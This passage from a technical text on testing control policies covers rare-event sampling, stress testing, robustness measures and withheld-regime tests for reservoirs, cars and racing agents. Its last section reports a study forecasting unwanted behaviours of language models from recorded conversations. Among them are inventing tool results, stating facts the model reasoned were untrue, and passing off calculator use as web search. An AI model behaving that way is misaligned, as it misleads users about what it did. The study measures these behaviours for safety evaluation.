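where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, let April inflow be normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and suppose the town floods if more than 130 units arrive. This happens in about one April in 32,000, so ordinary sampling would need about 3.2 million simulated Aprils for a relative standard error of 10%. If the tester instead draws inflows around a mean of 130, about half of them cause a flood. An inflow of 130 gets a weight of e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00034, and one of 140 gets e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005. About 450 draws then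 give the same precision.

These 450 draws estimate the generator's flood rate precisely, but that rate depends heavily on the assumed distribution, as the earlier comparison of normal and lognormal inflows showed.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose the policy leaves the town short of water whenever April inflow is below 5 units, which happens in about 1.2% of Aprils. The draws around 130 would almost never include such a month, so the tester would estimate a total failure rate of about 0.003%, with a small apparent error, when the true rate is nearly 400 times higher. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) requires the two distributions to have the same support, meaning that they can produce the same scenarios. The two normal distributions meet that condition, but 450 draws are far too few for it to help. If half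 the draws came from the original distribution, they would have a 94% chance of including at least one such dry month.

In a scenario with hundreds of variables, the tester can't choose q by hand. The cross-entropy method finds it in rounds:

1. Draw scenarios from the current distribution and run the policy in each.
2. Select the most dangerous few per cent, whether or not they ended in failure.
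3. Refit the distribution, using the weights, so that it produces similar scenarios more often.
4. Repeat until failures are common.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied this method to a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the tested car and five others. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic drove the other cars. The study counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a threshold. These are the estimated numbers of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a policy that used laser measurements instead of cameras:

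| Sampling | Below 0.14 seconds | Below 0.20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Ordinary, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling was as precise as about 2.5 times as many ordinary runs for the rarer event, but it did not improve precision for the more common one.

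The table leaves out the runs used to find the sampling distribution, which took 100 rounds of 5,000. Had the researchers used all 600,000 runs for ordinary sampling, the standard error for the rarer event would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling. A second test, on a policy that drove from camera images, used 20,000 runs for the search and 50,000 for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, its standard error was 18 per million. Ordinary sampling with the same 70,000 runs would have given roughly 29 to 39 per million, so in this test importance sampling was more precise even with the search included.

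In the dangerous scenarios the method found, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster than usual. Many of these runs were sideswipes, partly because the simulator measured time to collision from the car's centre, which makes a side impact look closer than a frontal one. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the estimated rate is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate, but that the method can still find dangerous scenarios when it isn't.

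A long scenario's weight is the product of many per-step ratios, as it is for a logged sequence. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) changes the other cars' behavior only at selected moments. The ratio is 1 at every unchanged step, so only the changed steps can inflate the variance. The paper reports that this greatly reduces the miles needed while keeping the estimate unbiased.

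### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, but doesn't estimate the failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used it to find near-collisions between aircraft using a prototype system that warns them about each other. The search is itself a learning problem in which the learner controls the environment and the tested policy stays fixed.

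Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each moment, the search chose how the pedestrians accelerated and what errors the car's sensors made. It received no penalty for reaching a collision, a penalty of at least 10,000 for ending a run without one, and a penalty at every earlier step of

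log(1 + M)

where M measures how unusual the chosen movements and errors were. The lowest total penalty therefore belongs to a collision that needs the least unusual events.

A search for reservoir failures would choose monthly inflows in the same way. Suppose inflows are independent and normally distributed, and the penalty for each month is half the squared number of standard deviations from average. One month at 4 standard deviations above average has a penalty of 8, while three months at 2 above have a total penalty of 6. If both sequences flood the town, the search would select the one with three wet months, which is e² ≈ 7 times as likely as the one with a single extreme month.

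Koren and colleagues found collisions in all three pedestrian arrangements they tried. In two, a pedestrian walked into the path of a car that was not at fault. In the third, the car was at fault because its driving rule ignored people until they stepped off the kerb. Only the third collision suggested a way to improve the policy. The search returned the other two because the researchers counted any collision as a failure, and they propose counting only those for which the car is responsible.

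The paper also compares two search algorithms. One based on a neural network used 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps, while a tree search used between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion. The paper reports that the network needed less than 1% as many steps, but in one arrangement it needed 43%. The tree-search figures are the steps in an average run multiplied by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. The network found a more likely collision than the tree search in every arrangement.

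"Most likely" here means likely under the assumed pedestrian model, in which people on average keep walking in the same direction. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method tends to find unavoidable failures and repeat the same types. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider variety of failures. Lee describes another variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A reservoir tester could use it to find floods that happen under a new release rule but not under the old one.

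### Making dangerous scenes from ordinary recordings

Testing a driving policy that uses cameras requires realistic images as well as dangerous movements. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) built three-dimensional reconstructions of 53 recorded street scenes in which they could move individual vehicles. Their program picks a point on the recorded car's future path and sends another vehicle to arrive there at the same time, or places a stationary one in the way. It also searches for a braking or steering manoeuvre that would avoid the crash, and rejects the scene if there isn't one. This excludes the unavoidable collisions that stress testing often finds.

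Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible path for the threatening vehicle. The program selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 passed the remaining checks, which included visual inspection. Once a scene had been reconstructed, each additional scenario took about three minutes of processing.

The researchers then trained two driving policies on 100 of these scenarios, mixed with ordinary driving, and tested them in 2,000 runs of a separate closed-loop benchmark. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, even though its plans had improved greatly in held-out scenarios from the new generator, where their average error from the computed safe path three seconds ahead dropped from 16.8 metres to 2.0. A tester who scored only single plans would have expected UniAD to become much safer.

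SparseDrive's final figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers kept the version from the second of five training rounds, where closed-loop performance was best. On ordinary recorded driving, SparseDrive's average distance from the human path three seconds ahead also rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

### Why found failures give no rate

SparseDrive's 52.7% collision rate comes from scenes designed to cause collisions, so it doesn't estimate how often the policy would crash on ordinary roads. *Research on the Physics–Intelligence Hybrid Theory Based Dynamic Scenario Library Generation* reports that a simulated car crashed in about 5% of runs when most scenarios came from a selected critical set, and in 0.04% when the researchers drew scenarios uniformly at random. Even the lower figure isn't an accident rate for real roads, because real traffic doesn't produce all scenarios equally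 often.

To estimate a failure rate from the failures a search finds, the tester must know how much more often the search produced each scenario than the generator would have. Importance sampling corrects for this difference with a weight on each scenario. Adaptive stress testing gives the likelihood of one path to failure, but the total failure rate includes every other path too. For example, three moderately wet months may be the most likely single way to flood the town, but many slightly different storms could together cause floods more often.

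The 3/N limit doesn't apply to a search either, because a search's attempts aren't independent draws from the generator. A search that makes 10,000 attempts without finding a failure may have spent most of them in one harmless area. That result is still some evidence of safety, especially if the same search quickly finds faults that the tester has planted in other policies, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

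### Describing where a policy fails

After many runs, the tester can use scenario discovery to look for simple conditions that separate the failed scenarios from the rest. A common technique, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), describes the failures with a box, meaning a range for each of a few variables. PRIM starts with a box that contains every scenario and cuts a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the scenarios, off whichever side leaves the highest share of failures inside. It repeats this to produce a series of smaller boxes for the tester to choose from.

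Two figures describe a box:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all scenarios inside the box

Suppose a release rule fails in 200 of 1,000 scenarios. The box defined by average inflow below 85% of the historical mean and capacity below 90 contains 150 scenarios, and the rule fails in 120 of them. The box's coverage is 60% (120 of 200 failures) and its density is 80% (120 of 150 scenarios). A wider box with 300 scenarios and 170 failures has a coverage of 85% but a density of only 57%. The smaller box is a more reliable warning of failure, but the wider one misses fewer failures. (Coverage in this sense is unrelated to whether logged data contain the actions a new policy would take.)

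A box describes some failures badly. In the invented reservoir, at least S + Q − 100 units pass the town, so the town must flood when storage and inflow add up to more than 150. Suppose the scenarios vary storage evenly from 0 to 100 and inflow evenly from 0 to 140. These floods fill a triangle on a chart of the two variables. The largest box inside the triangle has 100% density but only 50% coverage, and a box around the whole triangle has 100% coverage but only 50% density. Using the sum of storage and inflow as a single variable would give 100% coverage and density, but the tester has to think of combining them.

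*Deep Uncertainty in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Branzk, 2024) ran each of four policies under 25,000 sets of conditions in a five-reservoir model of the Zambezi river basin, and used PRIM to find the conditions that best explained poor results. These were low rainfall and weak seasonal variation. For three of the policies, the thesis sets the thresholds at which operators should change policy at 96.5% of historical average rainfall and 105% of the historical seasonal swing. It defines poor results as the worst 20% of outcomes, so which results count as poor depends on the conditions sampled. With more dry scenarios, some of these outcomes would no longer be among the worst 20%, and the thresholds could move. A fixed standard, such as a minimum amount of electricity, would avoid this.

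### Retesting forecast-based policies on Lake Ontario

Semmendinger and Steinschneider (2024), in *Influence of Subseasonal-to-Annual Water Supply Forecasts on Many-Objective Water System Robustness*, retested policies for the dam that controls Lake Ontario's outflow. They optimised release rules on water supplies from 1900 to 2020, using forecasts for the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. For each forecast length, one set of rules used forecasts of ordinary accuracy and another used perfect ones.

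To succeed, a new policy had to do at least as well as the dam's current rule, Plan 2014, on upstream flooding, downstream flooding and shipping. It could be at most 0.5% worse on hydropower, 5% worse on wetlands and 20% worse on recreational boating. Of 4,034 optimised policies, 257 met all six thresholds on the historical record.

The researchers tested four of these policies in detail in 660 scenarios, each about a century long. One was the historical record, 500 came from a generator that assumed a stationary climate, and 159 came from climate projections for the middle of this century. Each policy received the same kind of forecast in testing as in training.

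The chosen policy with ordinary 12-month forecasts met all the thresholds in 536 scenarios (81%), while the one with perfect 12-month forecasts met them in 267 (40%). The two policies with 6-month forecasts met them in 11% and 12% of scenarios.

The study's explanation for the surprising result with perfect forecasts is overfitting. A policy that knows a flood is coming can lower the lake well in advance. But under this release rule a lower lake also reduces the outflow, so the lake can refill before the flood peaks. The optimiser could adjust the rule's settings to avoid this for each flood in the record, but those adjustments didn't work for floods with different timing. Ordinary forecasts had different errors before each flood, which made such precise adjustments impossible.

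This is plausible, but the comparison of 536 with 267 involves only two policies, which the researchers chose partly based on local decision-makers' preferences. A wider comparison confirms that the policies were overfitted to the record, but not that perfect forecasts were the cause. About 100 policies with each type of 12-month forecast met every threshold on the record. In about three-quarters of the new scenarios, only 20 to 50 of them still did, depending on the type of forecast.

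Nearly all of the difference between the two policies also comes from a single threshold. The study's results for each objective imply that the policy with ordinary forecasts missed the wetland threshold in 79 scenarios and the policy with perfect forecasts missed it in 353. Without that threshold, both would have passed in at least 90% of scenarios.

The results also depended on which scenarios the researchers used, and the changed climate was not always harder. The policy with perfect 12-month forecasts met the threshold for flooding above the dam in 99% of the stationary scenarios and 82% of the climate-change ones, but it met the wetlands threshold more often in the changed climate (57% against 43%). The largest difference was in hydropower, where the policy with perfect 6-month forecasts met the threshold in 55% of stationary scenarios and none of the 159 climate-change ones. Its success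 rate across all 660 scenarios is 42%, because most of them are stationary. Weighting the two climates equally would lower it to about 28%.

For scenario discovery, Semmendinger and Steinschneider used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can describe more complicated patterns than a box. With ordinary 6-month forecasts, flooding above the dam was a problem mostly when rivers below it were high in autumn and winter. The dam then had to hold back water to protect people downstream, which raised the lake. The wetland failures of the policy with perfect 12-month forecasts had no clear boundary, so the conditions to watch for are much harder to specify.

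### Four measures and two winners

Testers should run competing policies on the same scenarios. Suppose policy A fails in 120 of 10,000 scenarios and policy B in 100. If each policy were tested on its own random set, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of about 15. If they share the same set and both fail in 95 of the scenarios, A alone fails in 25 and B alone in 5. The standard error of the difference is then about 5.5, so B is very probably better on scenarios from this generator.

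The choice is harder when each policy does better in different scenarios. Suppose two policies have these costs, in millions:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Policy B | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Best achievable | 8 | 10 | 20 |

Measured against the last row, regret is 2, 0 and 16 for A, and 10, 8 and 2 for B. Four common robustness measures then give:

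| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, equal weights | 18.7 | 19.3 | A |
| Worst case | 36 | 22 | B |
| Maximum regret | 16 | 10 | B |
| Share of scenarios costing at most 15 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |

Expected cost uses all the results but needs a probability for each scenario. If scenario 3 has probability w, A costs 10 + 26w on average and B costs 18 + 4w. A is cheaper when w is below 36%, which is only slightly more than the 33% scenario 3 gets under equal weighting. With equal weights, adding a second scenario like the third would raise the average to 23 for A and 20 for B, making B cheaper. A tester who includes several similar droughts in an ensemble may therefore change which policy ranks first without learning anything about how likely droughts are.

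The worst case needs no probabilities but depends entirely on the most extreme scenario. If the tester adds a flood so large that every policy costs 100, the worst case is 100 for both policies and no longer distinguishes between them. Both have zero regret in that flood, because no policy could have done better, so maximum regret still favours B.

Maximum regret has a different weakness because it depends on the estimate of the best achievable cost. Suppose someone finds a third policy that costs 1 in scenario 2 and 40 in each of the others. Nobody would want to use it, but it lowers the best achievable cost in scenario 2 from 10 to 1. B's regret there rises from 8 to 17 and A's from 0 to 9. A now has the lower maximum regret, at 16 against 17, although neither policy's costs have changed. If the best achievable cost comes from an optimiser that is given the whole scenario in advance, the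 measure also penalises policies for lacking that information.

The share of scenarios that meet a threshold is easy to explain, and it suits legal limits or a town's minimum water supply. It ignores how badly a policy fails, so A would score two out of three even if scenario 3 cost 3,600 instead of 36. The choice of threshold can also change which policy ranks higher. A passes in two scenarios at thresholds of 15, 20 and 25, while B passes in none at 15, two at 20 and all three at 25.

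The Lake Ontario study used this last measure, with thresholds set relative to Plan 2014's performance in the same scenario. A policy could therefore pass in a scenario with severe flooding if Plan 2014 did no better. This is reasonable for deciding whether to replace the current plan, but it doesn't show whether either plan would protect the shoreline.

None of these measures is right for every decision. An operator who can absorb an occasional loss of 36 million has good reason to minimise expected cost, while a town that would be bankrupted by such a loss should give more weight to the worst case. The people affected should agree on the measure before the results are known, because a tester who picks it afterwards can easily justify whichever policy was already the favourite. Reaching agreement can take longer than running the simulations. Semmendinger and Steinschneider say that disagreement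 over the right objectives was among the largest obstacles in their work with the lake's managers.

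## Withholding whole regimes from training

A policy that passes thousands of test scenarios may have been trained on very similar ones. To measure how it performs in an unfamiliar kind of condition, the tester can remove every example of that kind from the training data and use those examples only for testing. Of the tests that use existing data, this one comes closest to measuring what happens when conditions change.

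### Why a random split is not enough

Suppose the reservoir's 60-year record contains one severe drought, which lasted three years. A tester picks 12 years at random for testing and trains the policy on the other 48. In 51% of possible splits, all three drought years end up in the training data, so the test contains no drought. Another 49% divide the drought, so the policy is tested on one or two drought years after training on the rest. Only 0.6% of splits put the whole drought in the test.

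If the generator resamples the historical record, the tester has to remove a drought from the record before fitting the generator to keep that drought out of training. Holding back some of the simulated scenarios isn't enough, because most resampled series contain the driest recorded year, so a set of 50 training scenarios will almost certainly include it.

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a study of language-model agents, shows how much training on examples similar to the test tasks can raise scores. It trained an agent on 160 invented variants of 20 test tasks. The agent's success rate in one attempt rose from 26% to 85% on those 20 tasks and from 54% to 63% on 179 tasks from other families. The 20 tasks were harder at the start, which left more room for improvement, but a tester who had only those tasks would have greatly overestimated the gain elsewhere.

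Sometimes the whole data set lies within one regime. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a German building's battery and solar panels on 80% of their measurements, which ran from 24 June to 25 September, and tested the policies on the other 20%. Germany averages 262 hours of sunshine in August and 42 in December, so no split of these measurements could show how the policies would do in winter.

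### Removing a drought from the record

To withhold a regime from a historical record, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Define the regime by a fixed rule before seeing any results, for example every run of years with inflow below 70% of average.
2. Remove all periods that meet the rule, with a gap on each side, because a drought usually begins before it meets anyone's definition.
3. Use only the remaining data to fit the policy, the forecast model and any generator, and to choose settings.
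4. Run the finished policy through the withheld period, starting from the storage it would have reached by then.
5. Compare the result with that of a simple existing rule and of a policy trained on the full record.

Comparing policies on the withheld regime helps to separate the regime's difficulty from its unfamiliarity. Suppose the withheld drought costs 11 million under the new policy, 9 million under the old operator's rule and 8 million under a policy trained on the full record. Most of the 11 million is then due to the difficulty of the drought itself. The new policy's lack of training on the drought accounts for about 3 million, and probably less, because the full-record policy was tested on a drought it had trained on. The old rule would still have cost the operator 2 million less than the new policy.

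In markets, data from the years after a crisis also reflect its effects, such as new regulation and lower debt. To test how a policy trained in 2006 would have handled 2008, a tester has to remove everything after 2006 from the training data, not just the crisis.

For an ensemble, the tester groups scenarios by properties that affect how well the policy performs, such as average flow or the length of droughts, and withholds a whole group. Scenarios with a common origin, such as the same climate model, should be kept together, either in training or in testing.

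### Ninety-seven futures for northern California

Cohen and colleagues used their 97 climate scenarios to study how the choice of training scenarios affects a policy's results on others. They described each scenario's last three decades, 2070 to 2100, by average annual flow, peak snowpack and baseline regret. Baseline regret measures how far the current operating rules fall short of policies optimised for that one scenario with its whole future known. A clustering algorithm then sorted the scenarios into three groups, and the researchers split each group at random:

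| Group | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| High regret | 13 | 12 |
| Low regret, wet | 17 | 16 |
| Low regret, dry | 20 | 19 |
| All | 50 | 47 |

They trained policies on each group, each pair of groups and all three together, giving seven training sets. The four test sets were the three individual groups and all 47 test scenarios combined. In nine of the 28 combinations of training and test sets, the training set excludes the tested group.

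Each policy adjusts 34 settings in the existing rules, including how cautiously to read the snowpack forecast, how far to cut releases and when to start refilling after the flood season. The optimiser balances flood control, storage at the end of the year, flow through the river delta, water exports and hydropower. It returns a set of policies that make different compromises, and the score applies to the whole set:

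score = h(trained policies) / h(policies with perfect foresight)

where h is the volume between the current rules' results and those of the set, with one dimension for each objective. With two objectives and one policy in each set, h is the area of a rectangle. If the trained policy gains 3 units of storage and 4 of exports over the current rules, and perfect foresight would gain 5 and 6, the score is 12/30 = 0.4.

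Policies trained on the high-regret and wet groups together did best on the wet test scenarios, and those trained on the high-regret and dry groups together did best on the dry ones. Policies trained on the high-regret group alone did as well on the high-regret test scenarios as those trained on all 50 scenarios.

More surprisingly, policies trained on only the 13 high-regret scenarios did better in both the wet and the dry tests than policies trained on all 37 low-regret scenarios, even though the 37 came from the same groups as the tests. Adding dry scenarios to the training set made policies worse in the wet tests, and the training sets that included the low-regret wet group ranked lowest in the dry tests.

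High-regret scenarios are those in which the current rules leave the most room for improvement. Cohen and colleagues think that these scenarios also vary more from year to year, which exposes the optimiser to a wider range of extremes. The resulting policies hedge within the year, holding back water so the reservoirs are fuller in May and June. This helps in both wet and dry futures because snowpack, which used to store water until summer, shrinks in all 97 scenarios. But the policy they examined from the low-regret training set hedged too, so hedging alone can't explain the difference.

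The result is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than it appears, because the high-regret group contains both wet and dry futures, so training already covered both. The result better supports choosing training scenarios by regret. This also took less computing time, about 9,700 hours to find the high-regret scenarios and train on them, compared with 24,500 to train on all 50.

The training and test scenarios aren't fully independent either. All 97 come from 31 climate models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that training and test scenarios may share a model, an emissions assumption or components. If every model had supplied three scenarios and the split were random, each test scenario would have about a 77% chance of sharing its model with at least one training scenario.

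Before scoring, the researchers also dropped every policy that failed to beat the current rules in any test scenario. This filter can only lower a set's score, but an operator could not apply it in advance. The operator would have to choose one policy from the set without knowing which future will occur.

### Withheld floods

In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) withheld one year at a time from a ten-year record of forecasts for 14 California reservoirs. Their policies use forecasts as the Lake Mendocino policy does. The optimiser sets the storage limit and the number of forecast sequences that may exceed it, rewarding high storage and heavily penalising releases above the safe maximum.

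Policies trained on all ten years never exceeded the safe maximum release. With one year withheld, releases exceeded it on 20 days, but average storage mostly changed by less than 2% and would not have revealed the problem on its own. Twelve of those days were at Pine Flat and seven at Pardee, both in 2017, and one was at Exchequer in 2023. In every case, several floods arrived in quick succession and the reservoir was still nearly full from the previous flood.

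The experiment withheld ten years, but only two of them produced failures. Withholding a year without large floods gives little evidence of how a policy would handle a large flood.

Taylor and colleagues then used older inflow records, from before the forecasts began, to restrict how far the optimiser could raise the storage limit. They multiplied the upper bound by

largest 3-day inflow in the training years / largest 3-day inflow from 1994 to 2013

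If these inflows were 60 and 80 units, for example, the bound would fall by a quarter. With this restriction, no reservoir exceeded its safe maximum in the withheld years, and average storage fell by only 4%.

*Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026), from the research centre CW3E, summarises a later paper by Taylor and three co-authors that describes a harder test at Lake Oroville. The researchers scaled the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017 to the size of 100-, 200- and 300-year floods. They then measured the flood pool each policy needed, which is the space that must stay empty for the reservoir to get through the flood safely. A smaller pool leaves more room for water supply.

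They compared three types of policy. The first follows a risk curve, as at Lake Mendocino. They trained versions of it on all the hindcasts, on hindcasts without certain extreme events, and on synthetic forecasts. The second, model predictive control, has no risk curve and plans releases afresh each day from the latest forecast, minimising penalties for coming close to a spill and for drawing the lake too low. The third and simplest follows a guide curve based on forecast inflow over the next one to five days.

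Model predictive control performed well across the scaled floods when it used the actual forecast series. Across 100 synthetic forecast samples, however, the flood pool it required varied much more than under the other policies. Suppose it needs a pool of 10 units with the actual forecasts and between 5 and 40 across the samples, while a risk-curve policy needs 18 and between 14 and 24. Model predictive control looks better on the actual series, but the operator has to set the pool size before knowing which forecasts will come. Covering every sample would take 40 units with model predictive control and 24 with the risk-curve policy.

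Model predictive control plans around each forecast in detail, so it gains more from an accurate one and probably loses more from a misleading one. The actual series contains only one set of forecast errors for each flood. Scaling the same four floods to three sizes doesn't provide twelve independent tests.

The policies trained on synthetic forecasts were the most robust to forecast uncertainty, which Taylor and co-authors take as a sign that such training helps avoid overfitting to one forecast series. They tested these policies on synthetic samples not used in training, but the same generator produced both sets, so the test did not use a withheld regime. If the generator makes large false alarms too rare, as earlier checks suggested, they were too rare in both training and testing.

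Excluding the largest historical flood from training did no harm at Oroville, as long as the optimiser gave a low enough weight to avoiding drawdown. A low weight makes a policy more likely to draw down the reservoir before a possible flood, whether or not it has trained on a similar one. The cap on storage in the 2024 study had much the same effect. In both cases, caution imposed by the researchers could make up for the missing flood, so the Oroville result does not necessarily contradict the 2024 finding that policies need large floods in their training data.

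The choice of weight often mattered more than the type of policy. Its effect also varied among the four floods, even when all had the same 200-year size, because their timing and forecasts differed. A tester who defines a withheld regime only by flood size may therefore miss what makes it difficult.

### Unusual cars and unfamiliar rules

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, withheld unusual cars when training policies in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They scored about 500 cars by how much their mass, dimensions, power source and other features differed from those of the other cars. They then trained the policies on 80% of the cars and tested them on the 20% with the most unusual combinations of features. Withholding 100 cars at random would have made the test much easier, because most of them would have closely resembled cars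 in the training set.

The table compares two of the five methods. The "oracle" receives the car's specifications, while SPARC infers how the car handles from the car's recent responses. Lap times are relative to the game's built-in driver, and lower is better. A car that fails to finish counts as 2.

| Track | Method | Lap time, training cars | Lap time, withheld cars | Withheld cars that finished |
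|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | Oracle | 0.988 | 1.135 | 90.9% |
| Grand Valley | SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 98.1% |
| Nürburgring | Oracle | 0.980 | 1.118 | 89.6% |
| Nürburgring | SPARC | 1.025 | 1.120 | 89.0% |
| Catalunya | Oracle | 0.928 | 1.135 | 85.3% |
| Catalunya | SPARC | 0.943 | 0.963 | 100% |

The oracle was the fastest of the five methods on every track with the training cars, but the slowest on two of the three with the withheld cars. A likely reason is that an unusual car's specifications lie outside the range the oracle's network trained on, which makes its response unpredictable. Most of the gap between the oracle and SPARC at Grand Valley comes from unfinished laps. Among cars that finished, the averages are about 1.05 for the oracle and 1.03 for SPARC. At Grand Valley, SPARC was slightly faster than the best of the other methods that don't receive specifications. It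 was about level with the best of them at the Nürburgring and slightly slower at Catalunya.

In another experiment, Grooten and colleagues varied one car's power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, and between 50% and 150% in testing. The training range covers a quarter of the tested combinations by area. Testing on a grid like this can show how quickly performance declines with distance from the training range, which testing on a single withheld group can't.

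*Tape* (2026) tests agents on cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours, and withholds some of the update rules from training. All seven agents listed had success rates 30–42% lower under the withheld rules than under familiar ones. But the best of them succeeded only 8.2% of the time under familiar rules, so the benchmark shows little about how a competent policy would handle new rules.

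### Limits of the test

A tester can withhold only a regime that someone has already recorded or thought of. If a policy performs well in a withheld drought, that is some evidence that it would perform well in other unfamiliar droughts, but much weaker evidence that it would do so with a jammed gate. The operator will also normally retrain the policy on all the data before using it, since leaving out the worst drought on record would be wasteful. The test result then describes the training method, and the retrained policy itself has not been tested on an unfamiliar regime.

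There are also few regimes to withhold. Brodeur and colleagues note that hindcasts usually provide a single forecast sequence covering only the last 30 to 40 years. Suppose a tester withholds five regimes in turn, and the policy passes each time. Even if the five were a random sample of all the regimes the policy might meet, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. With three regimes, the limit would be 63%. Splitting a flood into many scenarios with slightly different timing gives a more precise result for that flood but doesn't add another regime.

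A regime is no longer unfamiliar to a policy if the developer broadens the training data to include it. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with five ranges of physical properties, such as mass and friction, and tested them on a fixed set of shifted conditions. Those conditions lay outside the two narrowest training ranges, partly outside the middle one and inside the two broadest. Broader training may be a good way to improve the policy, but once the training range includes the test conditions, the score no longer measures how the policy handles conditions outside that range.

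Repeated testing can have a similar effect even if none of the withheld data is added to training. Suppose an unsuitable policy has a 10% chance of passing the test on the withheld drought by luck. If a developer tests 20 such policies and their results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of feedback deliberately. Its outer search changes a policy's training reward, retrains the policy, and looks for changes that raise its score in separate validation environments. The policy never trains in those environments, but their scores influence its training, so the study uses further unseen environments for the final test. If a reservoir has only one severe drought on record, the tester has to choose between using that drought to improve the policy and keeping it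 for a single final test.

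## Testing language-model agents on recorded and generated tasks

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those that search the web, edit files or run commands. As a policy, it observes everything in the session so far, and its action is the next reply or tool call. Developers can test a new model on sessions recorded with an older one, or on scenarios written by people or other models. They often have millions of recorded sessions, but a new model may have tools or permissions the old one lacked.

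### Continuing recorded conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests new models on recorded ChatGPT conversations:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation at a decision point, here just after one of the user's messages.
3. Discard everything after the cut and let the new model write the next response.
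4. Have a grading model check each response for a fixed list of unwanted behaviours, and use the share of responses that show each one as its forecast rate.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

This test needs no simulated user because it stops after one response from the new model. However, the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the forecast describes how the new model behaves in situations the old one led to.

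The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 unwanted behaviours. It excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the observed rates. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
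|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing (helping with it) | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Its rate tripled, although the forecast was for a decline. Most errors were much smaller, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation arises simply because some behaviours are always much more common than others, a problem that also affects robot tests that combine easy and hard tasks.

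A simpler forecast is that the new model will behave like the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the recorded-conversation test was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that, among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test was more accurate for 8. That comparison favours their method because it includes only behaviours for which a forecast of no change was wrong, and a tester can't identify those in advance.

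The test did better than OpenAI's usual benchmark, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. Across three releases and nine types of disallowed content, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test was right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses in those cases involved extremist content, for which they gave no prediction because no model had failed on any prompt.

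The researchers made their original GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, they improved their method and filed new forecasts, still without having seen the outcomes. With the original forecasts, the advantage over the difficult prompts in predicting GPT-5.4's rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. Apart from sampling noise, any gap between simulated and observed rates in this test must come from the test setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors, and without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used in the test and in the live product, and they have since corrected this difference. Changes in conversations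 from one model to the next mattered less, although all these models served the same product within eight months.

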